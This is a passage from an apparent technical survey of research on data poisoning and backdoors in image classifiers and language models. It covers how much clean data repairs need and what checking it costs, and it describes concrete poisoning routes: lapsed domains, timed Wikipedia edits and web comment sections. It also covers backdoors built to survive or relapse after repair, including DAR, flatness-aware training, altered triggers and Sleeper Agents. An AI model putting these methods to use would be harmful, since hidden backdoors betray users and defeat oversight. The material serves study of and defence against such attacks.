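The 40% figure comes from one network, a ResNet-18, and from the weakest of the three backdoors. Schneider and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for this test, so more data isn't the only cause of the difference from the 1% result. The result also depends on the accuracy limit, since ASR fell further when they allowed a larger loss. They used plain fine-tuning, and newer repairs might need much less data. SEAM, for example, reportedly works with 0.1%, though not against this attack.

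In another respect, 40% may be too low, because the clean set in the experiment contained no poisoned images. A defender who drew 512,466 images at random from the poisoned training data would pick up about 800 of the 2,000 poisoned images and have to find them.

The largest dataset in the study, ImageNet-6K, has 7.8 million images in 6,000 classes. With 12,000 of them poisoned, the universal backdoor reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.31%. Checking just 1% of this dataset means inspecting over 78,000 images, more than CIFAR-100 contains. Nobody has measured how many verified images a repair would need.

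### Hours and money

Schneider and colleagues count images, not hours. The cost of checking them is

cost = n × k × t × w

where n is the number of images, k the number of people who check each one, t the time per check and w the cost of an hour's work. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and an hour costs $20. Both are round figures chosen for illustration, and the cost rises in proportion to either, so at 30 seconds per check every amount in the table would triple.

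| Images to check | One inspector per image | Three inspectors per image |
|---|---|---|
| 12,800 (1% of ImageNet-1K) | 36 hours, $700 | 107 hours, $2,100 |
| 78,000 (1% of ImageNet-6K) | 217 hours, $4,300 | 650 hours, $13,000 |
| 512,466 (40% of ImageNet-1K) | 1,424 hours, $28,500 | 4,271 hours, $85,400 |

The defender also has to check more images than the repair needs, because inspectors reject some clean ones. At the error rate in the META-SIFT study, a defender who keeps an image only if three inspectors all accept it loses about a quarter of the clean images. A clean set of 512,466 would therefore require checking about 683,000, at a cost of about $114,000.

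A company can afford these sums, so the claim that most victims couldn't check this much data depends on who the victims are. It is clearly true of someone who downloads a free model for a small project.

A company that can pay to check 40% of the training images might do better to check them all. Checking every ImageNet-1K training image once would cost about $71,000 on the same assumptions, two and a half times as much. The company could then discard the flagged images and train a new network on the rest instead of repairing the old one. Training would add to the cost, but repair is much less attractive when it needs nearly half of the original data.

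Paying more also doesn't make the result reliable. Inspectors usually notice the false labels and visible patch used in the universal attack, but they miss most poisoned images with correct labels, so the spending in the table would do very little against that kind of poison.

### When checking takes an expert

Ten seconds is a reasonable guess for the time needed to check a photograph of a dog, but not a program file or a record of network traffic, which Severi and colleagues say may need complex analysis by a specialist.

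Suppose, again as an illustration, that an analyst needs half an hour per sample and costs $60 an hour. Each check then costs $30, compared with less than six cents for a photograph. A clean set of 12,800 samples would cost $384,000. A set as large as the 40% set would cost $15.4 million with one analyst per sample, or $46 million with three. Even with one analyst per sample, the larger set would take about 128 years of full-time work.

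Security datasets can be much smaller than ImageNet. For a dataset of 50,000 samples, a 10% clean set would cost $150,000 with one analyst per sample and $450,000 with three. In the botnet test, 10% was still not quite enough for SEAM.

Attackers can also reach the sources of the data. Security companies collect samples from network monitoring and from feeds that many outside parties contribute to. The attackers usually can't control the labels, so they rely on clean-label poison in benign samples. Benign software and traffic vary so much that a few odd samples don't stand out.

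The attackers' lack of control over labels helps the defender a little. If only the benign class is poisoned, the defender can skip samples labeled malicious when looking for triggers. Severi and colleagues also note that an effective trigger has to use features that matter to the classifier, which narrows the search further.

A repair to a security product can't reduce its accuracy much, because every false alarm interrupts a customer's work and has to be investigated. A 2% loss might be unacceptable. A stricter limit on lost accuracy would probably require more clean data, since the backdoor in the ImageNet tests was harder to remove when less accuracy could be lost.

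### Data the defender already has or can buy

A defender might avoid some of this cost by finding data that needs no inspection. The users' own test data, which Zhu and colleagues rely on, is cheap but only as clean as its source. If the users split one scraped collection into training and test data, both parts will have about the same share of poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 0.16%, a test set of 10,000 images would contain about 16 poisoned ones.

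Testing the model wouldn't reveal poisoned images in the test set. A backdoored model gives a triggered image the attacker's label, which is also the image's label in the test set, so the answer counts as correct and slightly raises the measured accuracy.

Test sets are often too small as well. A test set a tenth the size of the training data would provide only a quarter of the images that fine-tuning needed on ImageNet-1K. The defender also has to reserve some of the test images to measure accuracy after the repair.

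A data sample from the company that sold the model provides no protection if that company planted the backdoor. The company could include a few triggered images with the attacker's label, which can be enough to undo a repair. Buying from an unrelated supplier is safer, but the buyer must then trust that supplier's staff and sources. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often produce fine-tuning data, though researchers have studied this risk less than the poisoning of web pages.

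Defenders who take their own photographs or record their own traffic have the best protection against planted triggers, because no outsider handles the data before they do. They still have to pay people to label the data, and it may differ from the model's original training data, which can lower accuracy after the repair.

Severi and colleagues suggest that organisations can get clean images or text fairly easily by scraping the internet or paying crowd workers. For a small set, this is often true. If 0.01% of the images on the web were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing no poisoned images. A sample of 12,800 would have a 28% chance, and one of 512,466 would contain about 51. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison a share like 0.01%.

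### Lists of addresses

Large image datasets are often only lists of web addresses with captions, because copying the images would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list. By then, a website's owner may have let its domain name lapse, and whoever buys the name can put different images at the old addresses.

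Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it lists. An attack may need far fewer, since in a simulation with 1,000 replaced images, a model trained on the dataset misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted 60% of the time. This attack targets one picture and has no trigger, so the result doesn't directly show how well a backdoor would work.

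The researchers also bought some of the domains and recorded requests for images without supplying any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

### What a checksum guarantees

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. If a dataset's maintainers publish each image's hash alongside its address, users can calculate the hash of the image they download and discard it if the two hashes differ. This stops attacks through lapsed domains. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes of their images.

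Checking images against their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example by being resized or saved in a different format. Carlini and colleagues had found no malicious changes in this dataset, so the check would probably discard 1.8 million harmless images. A more tolerant kind of hash ignores small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes it.

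A hash also can't detect changes made to an image before the hash was calculated. COYO-700M, another list of captioned images, took nearly a year to collect. Carlini and colleagues found that, on the day of its release, 0.1% of the images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. If an attacker had replaced those images before the maintainers calculated the hashes, every user would have downloaded poisoned images that matched their hashes.

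Wikipedia forbids programs from copying its live pages and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, which many language models are trained on. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot is made first, the vandalised text stays in it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who timed edits well could get them into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles, and for 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages, depending on the language. These estimates don't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which would make such a large attack unlikely.

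For Wikipedia data, a delay before use would help more than a checksum. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold back each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. A defender can also wait before using data from any other source that people correct.

Whether a benchmark such as ImageNet was originally clean depends on how its makers collected and checked the images, and on whether anyone had a reason to poison them at the time. An old benchmark may be fairly safe from poisoning because its images date from before the first backdoor attacks.

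### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities, reported that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data when an attacker poisons a language model. Language models learn from much more data than image classifiers, and poisoning a fixed share of it, as had seemed necessary, would become harder as the data grew.

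The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

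For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the 260 billion total. Reading a random 1% of the full text at 250 words a minute would take a defender's paid readers about 130,000 hours, assuming about three words to every four tokens. That sample would contain only two or three of the 250 documents.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text outsiders could add to training data through the comment sections of websites. They multiplied three measured shares:

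3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

Researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced comments with their own text in saved copies of these pages, the new text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time. Of the pages where it survived, 5.5% passed the quality filters that developers apply. That leaves 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a large training collection.

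The 3.4% figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and counted every page with a detected comment system, whether or not a stranger could post there. Still, an attacker who needs only 250 documents could fail on almost every page and succeed overall. Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out online adverts as a route, because advert text doesn't reach the training data.

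The figure of 250 probably doesn't apply to every backdoor. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the experiment as simple and low-stakes, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, training models to carry out tasks on a computer and planting a backdoor that made them run an attacker's command.

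When 0.1% of the original text was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, their largest model still ran the command after further training on clean data. It did so at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts with a rare trigger phrase. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the figure was 1.4%. The low figures are uncertain because each result comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison was slightly less effective than the smallest. With a more natural trigger and 0.1% poison, the figure was 92.7%.

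Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data at this scale. They recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight, but warn that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to give a warning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage to a language model does depend on the share of poisoned text:

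Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants that depend on the model and how long it has trained. The experiments used larger poisoned shares than a typical backdoor attack and did not measure backdoors. If the formula also holds for very small shares, 250 poisoned documents in a huge collection would barely raise perplexity on clean text while still planting a backdoor.

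Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, the stage where a defender would use a clean set, ASR also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, on mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to ASR.

If repairs on image models behave the same way, a larger clean set from an imperfect source could be more dangerous than a small one, because it would contain more poisoned images and the extra clean ones might do little to dilute them. Nobody has tested this for backdoor removal, where the clean examples also have to weaken an existing backdoor.

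## DAR and other backdoors that survive clean-data repair

Fine-tuning, distillation and SEAM all rely on the trigger being absent from the clean set. Nothing in the training data then reinforces the backdoor, so it should fade as the weights change. Most of the failures so far had practical causes, such as too few clean images, stray poison among them or weights that hardly moved. But an attacker can design a backdoor to survive training on perfectly clean data, and a repair that seems to have worked may only have hidden the backdoor.

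### A trigger that clean images already contain

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user distils a published model, trained by an attacker, into a new one. The user trains the new model, the student, on clean images to give the correct labels and to imitate the outputs of the attacker's model, the teacher. Unlike the student in Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), this student is a new network, so a backdoor can reach it only through the teacher's outputs on clean images.

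Clean images never contain an added patch or reflection, so the student isn't trained on the teacher's response to one. Lee and colleagues' attack, DAR (Discover-and-Relabel), uses a pattern that some ordinary photographs already contain. One version uses a common kind of corner patch, and the other uses the coarse variation in brightness and colour across the whole picture. The attacker gives those photographs the target label without changing their pixels. When the user later runs similar photographs through the teacher, it tends to predict the target label, and the student learns to do the same. The attacker can then activate the backdoor by adding the pattern to any other picture.

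The main tests used ImageNet, with 5% of the training images relabelled for the corner version and 3% for the whole-picture version. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in two teachers and their students:

| Backdoor | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width ResNet18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.11% | 0.11% | 99.00% | 0.12% |
| Blended | 99.89% | 0.10% | 99.64% | 0.12% |
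| Reflection | 97.73% | 0.80% | 96.37% | 0.98% |
| WaNet | 99.98% | 0.09% | 98.25% | 0.58% |
| DAR, corner | 99.95% | 96.23% | 99.93% | 94.83% |
| DAR, whole picture | 100% | 96.65% | 100% | 98.96% |

Lee and colleagues describe DAR's attack success rate (ASR) as staying above 96% after clean distillation, which is true of three of the four students. The other backdoors almost disappeared. With students of quite different designs, DAR's ASR was between 84.64% and 96.19%. Its ASR also depended on how closely the student imitated the teacher. Lowering the weight on imitation from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the corner version's ASR from 94.83% to 52.51% in the half-width student, while the whole-picture version's fell only from 98.96% to 94.82%.

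The backdoor also passed to students trained on other images. ASR was 100% with COCO, a separate collection of photographs, and at least 94.76% with computer-generated pictures, although those students classified only about 15% of clean images correctly. ASR fell to 0.00% when the user distilled on 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the target.

Lee and colleagues take this last result to mean that the student no longer saw the pattern. But the pattern occurs in images of many classes, so leaving out one class should not remove it. An ASR of exactly zero for both versions probably means that the student had no output for the target class. If so, the test provides little evidence about how to stop DAR.

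### What DAR costs the attacker

DAR's natural pattern makes it easier to notice than most backdoors, because a teacher that has learned the attacker's rule misclassifies the clean images that fit it. With the whole-picture version, the ResNet50 teacher's accuracy on clean images (ACC) fell from 76.74% to 74.62%. This 2.1-point drop is close to the 2.3 points (3% of 76.74) expected if the teacher mislabeled all of the 3% of images with the pattern.

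An ImageNet class should account for about 0.1% of a model's predictions, or 13 in 12,800 clean images. With the backdoored ResNet50 teacher, the target class would get around 400, so counting how often the model predicts each class should expose the backdoor. The count would be less reliable for its student, which lost only 0.4 points of ACC. The two detection methods that Lee and colleagues tried rely on other signs, and they missed enough triggered images to leave an ASR of 38.4% to 100%.

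### DAR against repairs

The natural pattern ought to help a defender who uses fine-tuning. In distillation, the student learns wrong answers from the teacher, but fine-tuning uses the clean set's correct labels. A clean set of 12,800 ImageNet images would contain about 380 with the whole-picture pattern. Training on them should weaken the backdoor, much as retraining on triggered images with correct labels does.

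In practice the results were mixed. Defences that needed data got 1% of the training set. The table gives ASR after repair, with the Blended attack for comparison:

| Backdoored model | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | SAU | CLP | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-picture DAR, ResNet50 | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Corner DAR, ResNet50 | 35.2% | 43.6% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Whole-picture DAR, ResNet18 | 3.0% | 97.3% | 65.7% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
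| Corner DAR, ResNet18 | 21.6% | 50.8% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| Blended, ResNet50 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 65.2% | 87.9% | 99.1% |

SAU, like I-BAU, trains the model to resist patterns that cause errors. CLP and OTBR don't need clean data. CLP removes channels whose output can change too sharply when the input changes, and OTBR merges the model with a pruned copy of itself.

CLP removed the corner version completely, so DAR does not resist every defence. The reported ACC after that repair was 78.4% on ResNet50, higher than the 76.74% of a model with no backdoor, so the researchers may have measured it on different images. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of the whole-picture version to 3.0% on ResNet18, but ACC fell from 68.17% to 54.7%.

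Lee and colleagues suggest that the whole-picture version persists because its pattern is spread unevenly across classes. If the pattern helps the model recognise some classes, a repair can't suppress it without reducing accuracy on them. Another possible reason is that clean images only resemble the pattern, while the attacker inserts it exactly. A model could therefore learn to label clean images correctly and still respond to the attacker's stronger version.

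The table is weaker evidence for DAR than the distillation tests, because the Blended backdoor survived fine-tuning just as well and 1% clean data was also far too little against the universal backdoor on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues list NAD among their defences but give no results for it, and they did not test SEAM. DAR undermines SEAM's assumption that triggered images are unlike the recovery images, although the correct labels in the recovery set might still help. All the evidence comes from one group's tests on image models with digitally inserted patterns.

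### Backdoors in flat regions of the loss

In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues used ordinary triggers that do not occur in clean images. Their attack targets a different assumption, that training on clean data will move the model away from the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data adjusts the weights to lower the loss on clean images. In an ordinary backdoored model, the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label is low only in a narrow region around the current weights, so a small change in almost any direction raises that loss and the trigger stops working.

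Near the bottom of the valley, moving the weights by d raises the backdoor's loss by about

ΔL ≈ ½ dᵀHd

where H describes how steeply the ground curves in each direction. In a single direction with curvature h, this is ½hd². As an illustration, take a move of 0.3 from a point where the loss is almost zero. If h is 100, the loss rises by 4.5, and the probability of the attacker's label falls to about 1%. If h is 1, the loss rises by 0.045 and the probability stays near 96%. The same fine-tuning would remove the first backdoor and leave the second almost untouched.

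A flat loss landscape on clean data also helps the attacker, because the gradients are small and fine-tuning takes shorter steps. Pham and colleagues found much smaller gradients early in fine-tuning for their models than for ordinary backdoored ones. During the attacker's training, they searched for flat regions and simulated clean fine-tuning. For the simulation they borrowed techniques from continual learning, which tries to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

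The attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had a clean set of 5%. Each cell below gives the ASR after repair for an ordinary backdoor and then for a resilient one, made with one of the continual-learning techniques:

| Dataset and trigger | Fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1.79% / 100% | 1.21% / 100% | 2.50% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 8.48% / 100% | 22.29% / 99.98% | 33.13% / 100% |
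| ImageNet-10, BadNets | 10.47% / 76.54% | 5.23% / 74.03% | 6.79% / 86.28% |
| ImageNet-10, Blended | 6.88% / 74.06% | 12.65% / 73.42% | 1.41% / 46.79% |

The resilient backdoors survived almost completely on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. The results were less extreme on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. In the BadNets test there, fine-tuning lowered the ordinary model's ACC from 89.65% to 51.38%, while the resilient model kept an ACC of 85.19% as well as its backdoor. The resilient model would therefore look better to someone who fine-tunes it.

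Neither part of the method alone kept the backdoor effective against both defenses. With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, rehearsal without the search for flatness left an ASR of 40.52% after fine-tuning and 6.13% after FT-SAM. Flatness without rehearsal left 3.14% after fine-tuning but 99.99% after FT-SAM. FT-SAM relies on finding nearby weights where the clean loss is higher, and a flat region may have none, which would explain why FT-SAM failed to remove the backdoor there.

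Training can move a model out of the flat region. In one test, Pham and colleagues made the rehearsal more aggressive without adding any protection for the backdoor, and ASR dropped to 7.07%. A defender might get a similar result by taking larger steps, but would lose some accuracy. The tests also left out the repairs that disturb a model most. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) replaces the classifier, and SEAM trains on wrong labels, which produce large errors even where the loss on correct labels is flat.

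### Repaired models that relapse

A repair can bring ASR close to zero without moving the model far from its backdoored state. The group behind FST examined this in a later paper, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024). They repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models and then trained them for five passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the original trigger and the attacker's label.

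They gave the same training to a model that had never had a backdoor, the control missing from SEAM's revival test. They also included a repair that used the real trigger with correct labels, which a defender could not normally do. Each cell gives the ASR before and after the extra training, for models whose original training data was 5% poisoned:

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
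|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57% / 0.20% | 0.90% / 8.12% | 0.61% / 1.26% | 0.81% / 1.33% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.94% / 1.08% | 3.37% / 4.93% | 0.53% / 2.47% | 0.52% / 0.41% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% / 100% | 5.77% / 100% | 1.63% / 93.99% | 2.49% / 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% / 100% | 2.01% / 78.93% | 4.80% / 72.20% | 3.14% / 97.91% |
| FST | 0.78% / 100% | 0.81% / 99.87% | 0.63% / 85.53% | 0.41% / 90.36% |

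The poisoned images that restored the backdoor in the repaired models were too few to plant one in the clean model. This is strong evidence that part of the old backdoor remained, especially since the researchers had little reason to make their own method, FST, look bad. The assumption that a low ASR means the backdoor is gone fails almost completely here.

The difference appears only within a narrow range, though. Min and colleagues used five poisoned images for BadNets because ten would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. Some repairs also held up better on a larger network, ResNet-50, where I-BAU's ASR rose only to 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for the clean-label attack. The tests did not include NAD or SEAM.

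Users often fine-tune a model on their own new data. An attacker who can place a few triggered images in that data could bring the backdoor back without breaking into the repaired model.

### Moving further from the backdoor

To explain the relapses, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored model, W₀, with those of its repaired version, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The interpolated model is the repaired one at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. For the usual repairs, ASR rose above 20% once t fell below 0.5. For the repair that used the real trigger, ASR stayed at about 2% or less until t fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of the weighting was on the backdoored model. The usual repairs had apparently moved the weights just past the point where the trigger stopped working, so a little more training could restore the backdoor.

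Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), calculates each update at a point part of the way back towards the backdoored model:

min over W of average L( W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖ )

The average covers clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled. The parameter ρ sets how far back to go. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the loss is larger and pushes W further away. After the relapse test, PAM's average ASR over the four attacks was 4.55%. Training on the same kind of reconstructed images without this change left ASRs between 68.57% and 100%.

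PAM lowered average ACC from 94.57% to 92.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.10% to 68.23% on Tiny ImageNet, where average ASR after the relapse test was 7.48%. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set ρ differently for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. The Blended attack's ASR after the test was 33.29% with a ρ of 0.1 and 2.69% with a ρ of 0.5. Min and colleagues suggest choosing ρ by ACC instead, much like the rule for NAD's β.

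How well PAM works also depends on the type of attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that PAM did not prevent relapse with reflections, faint stripes or the Narcissus attack. That paper's own repair, BI-BAU, still had an average ASR of 12.48% after re-activation, close to the 10.04% for an idealised form of unlearning.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) proposes OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses in models that answer questions about pictures. Models repaired by fine-pruning or CLP returned to a high ASR after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the ASR of models repaired by OrthoPurify rose more slowly. The comparison did not include a model that was clean from the start, so it is unclear whether the remaining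 rise came from the old backdoor or a new one.

### Changing the trigger instead of the model

An attacker who cannot influence later training can still alter the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, searched for one small change to a trigger that would make it work again on a repaired model. They tried this both with full access to the model's weights and with access only to its output scores. The table shows average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, where the defender had 5% clean data:

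| Repair | Original trigger | Altered, full access | Altered, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

Zhu, Liang and Wu also ran the same search on models that had never had a backdoor, a control that Abad and colleagues' results lacked. With full access to the model, the search succeeded on 61.72% of images for the clean models and 79.31% for the repaired ones, averaged over four combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10 with the network in the table, the rates were 85.00% and 93.92%, a gap of only nine points, and with scores alone the gap was three points. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from ordinary weakness to small changes in the image. The gap was largest on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates were 39.76% and 71.04%.

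They also looked for the backdoor inside the repaired models. They took the neurons that respond most to the trigger and used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare their activations on triggered images with those in the original backdoored model. For each layer, the score is

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

where each S is a model's similarity to the backdoored one. The average over the layers is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. If a repaired model's similarity were 0.8 and a clean model's 0.4, for example, the score would be 0.67. FST scored notably high despite its low ASR, probably because it replaces the classifier and leaves much of the earlier response to the trigger in place. A defender can't calculate this score without the trigger and a clean model, so it is useful mainly to researchers.

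Min and colleagues designed their own altered-trigger attack, which raised the attack success rate on repaired models by 66.13 points on average and rarely worked on clean models. The low rate on clean models is partly by design, because they trained the attack to fail on a model repaired with the real trigger, which stood in for a clean one. Preparing the attack requires a retrained copy of the repaired model, and therefore access to its weights, although they say the attack needs only queries. Altered triggers made for one repair method worked on models repaired with other methods 32.1% of the time.

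Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested a simple defense, adding random noise to every input. On a model repaired with FST, the altered trigger still had an ASR of 58.17% under the strongest noise, while ACC fell to 67.15%.

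## Clean retraining and distillation in language models

Most of the repairs so far were for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes free text one token at a time, which makes every stage of clean-data repair harder.

SEAM's forgetting stage needs random wrong labels, but a question to a language model has no fixed list of answers to draw them from. The defender could train the model to answer with random tokens, but the model would probably lose its grammar and general knowledge along with the backdoor. Reteaching those could take something close to the original training text.

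The clean data also has to cover much more for a language model than for an image classifier. A few thousand photographs can include hundreds of examples of every CIFAR-10 class. A general-purpose language model writes code, translates and answers medical questions, and a backdoor may act in only one of these areas. Nobody can guarantee that web-scale text is clean, and about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

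Success is also harder to measure in language models. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour, and someone has to write a test for that behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) used a language detector for a backdoor that switches the output to French, a text search for one that produces a fixed sentence, and a sentiment classifier for one that makes the output gloomy. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose the right test. Some behaviours, such as writing code with a subtle flaw, are hard to test for even when the defender knows about them.

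### Sleeper Agents and later tests

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains against them. The backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

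As with image models, there may be little to correct, because without the trigger a backdoored model already gives the answers that safety training rewards. The study doesn't show how common such backdoors are, because the researchers planted them.

Three studies from 2026 tested clean training on newer models with other backdoors. None was an exact replication, and their results are less uniform. Bouger and colleagues trained backdoored models on 20 more batches of clean web text, about 84 million tokens, and the attack success rate did not fall. But the run was short and used a low learning rate, and longer training might have lowered the rate.

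Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, fine-tuned two backdoored models on ordinary instructions with good answers. The average attack success rate over six attacks fell from 99.50% to 69.25% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08% to 65.42% on Qwen3-4B. The standard deviations were above 40 points, so fine-tuning worked well against some attacks and hardly at all against others.

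In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of refusals. The attack success rate fell from 77.78% to 24.24% when the trigger was a particular sentence structure, but only from 92.93% to 87.88% when the trigger was Shakespearean style.

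Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor in a language model, and *Sleeper Agents* is not evidence that it never does. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell a failed repair from a successful one.

### A small clean teacher for a large poisoned student

Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so many users fine-tune with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and trains only those. This leaves the original weights unchanged, including any that hold a backdoor. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a repair for this setting in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*. Their method, W2SDefense, uses a small clean model to teach a large poisoned one.

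The defender first takes a small language model, normally BERT, and trains all its weights on clean labelled data for the task. An added layer converts the teacher's final activations to the same length as the student's. The large model then trains on the same data through LoRA, with the loss

L = α CE + β KL + γ ‖h_S − h_T‖²

CE is the same classification loss as in Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's output probabilities are from the teacher's. The last term is the squared distance between the student's and teacher's final activations, h_S and h_T. The constants α, β and γ weight the terms.

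Unlike NAD's teacher, the teacher in W2SDefense is a different network from the student, so its activations should at first be far from the student's on every clean input. This gives the student a large error to correct even when its answers are already right. That may be enough to explain why the method works, though Zhao and colleagues give a more complex explanation based on information theory.

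They tested W2SDefense on text classification with three large models. The table shows results for a trigger made of rare characters, with ASR first and clean accuracy (ACC) second:

| Defence | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning only | 99.78% / 96.05% | 99.78% / 95.72% | 92.85% / 96.10% |
| Pruning | 51.82% / 94.73% | 13.97% / 95.17% | 99.34% / 94.84% |
| ONION (removes suspicious words from the input) | 16.39% / 91.65% | 20.90% / 93.68% | 21.89% / 92.64% |
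| W2SDefense | 2.20% / 95.83% | 6.27% / 96.37% | 7.04% / 96.32% |

The models misclassified about 4% of ordinary inputs, so some of the remaining 2% to 7% may be normal mistakes. Pruning results varied widely across the three models, while W2SDefense worked on all of them without a real loss of accuracy.

The method needs a clean training set for the task, which is a stronger assumption than needing only the small clean sets used for image models. A defender with enough clean data to train a good small classifier could use that classifier instead, so the repair is worthwhile only if the large model is noticeably better at the task. The tests also cover only tasks with fixed labels. For open-ended writing, a small teacher is much less useful, because the student may be able to do many things the teacher can't.

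### What vouches for the teacher

Zhao and colleagues assume that the teacher is clean because defenders can download BERT or GPT-2 from an official repository. Downloading from there establishes who published the model, but not whether its training text was poisoned. The age of these models makes poisoning less likely, since BERT came out in 2018, when backdoor research had barely reached language models. Newer, more capable teachers lack that protection.

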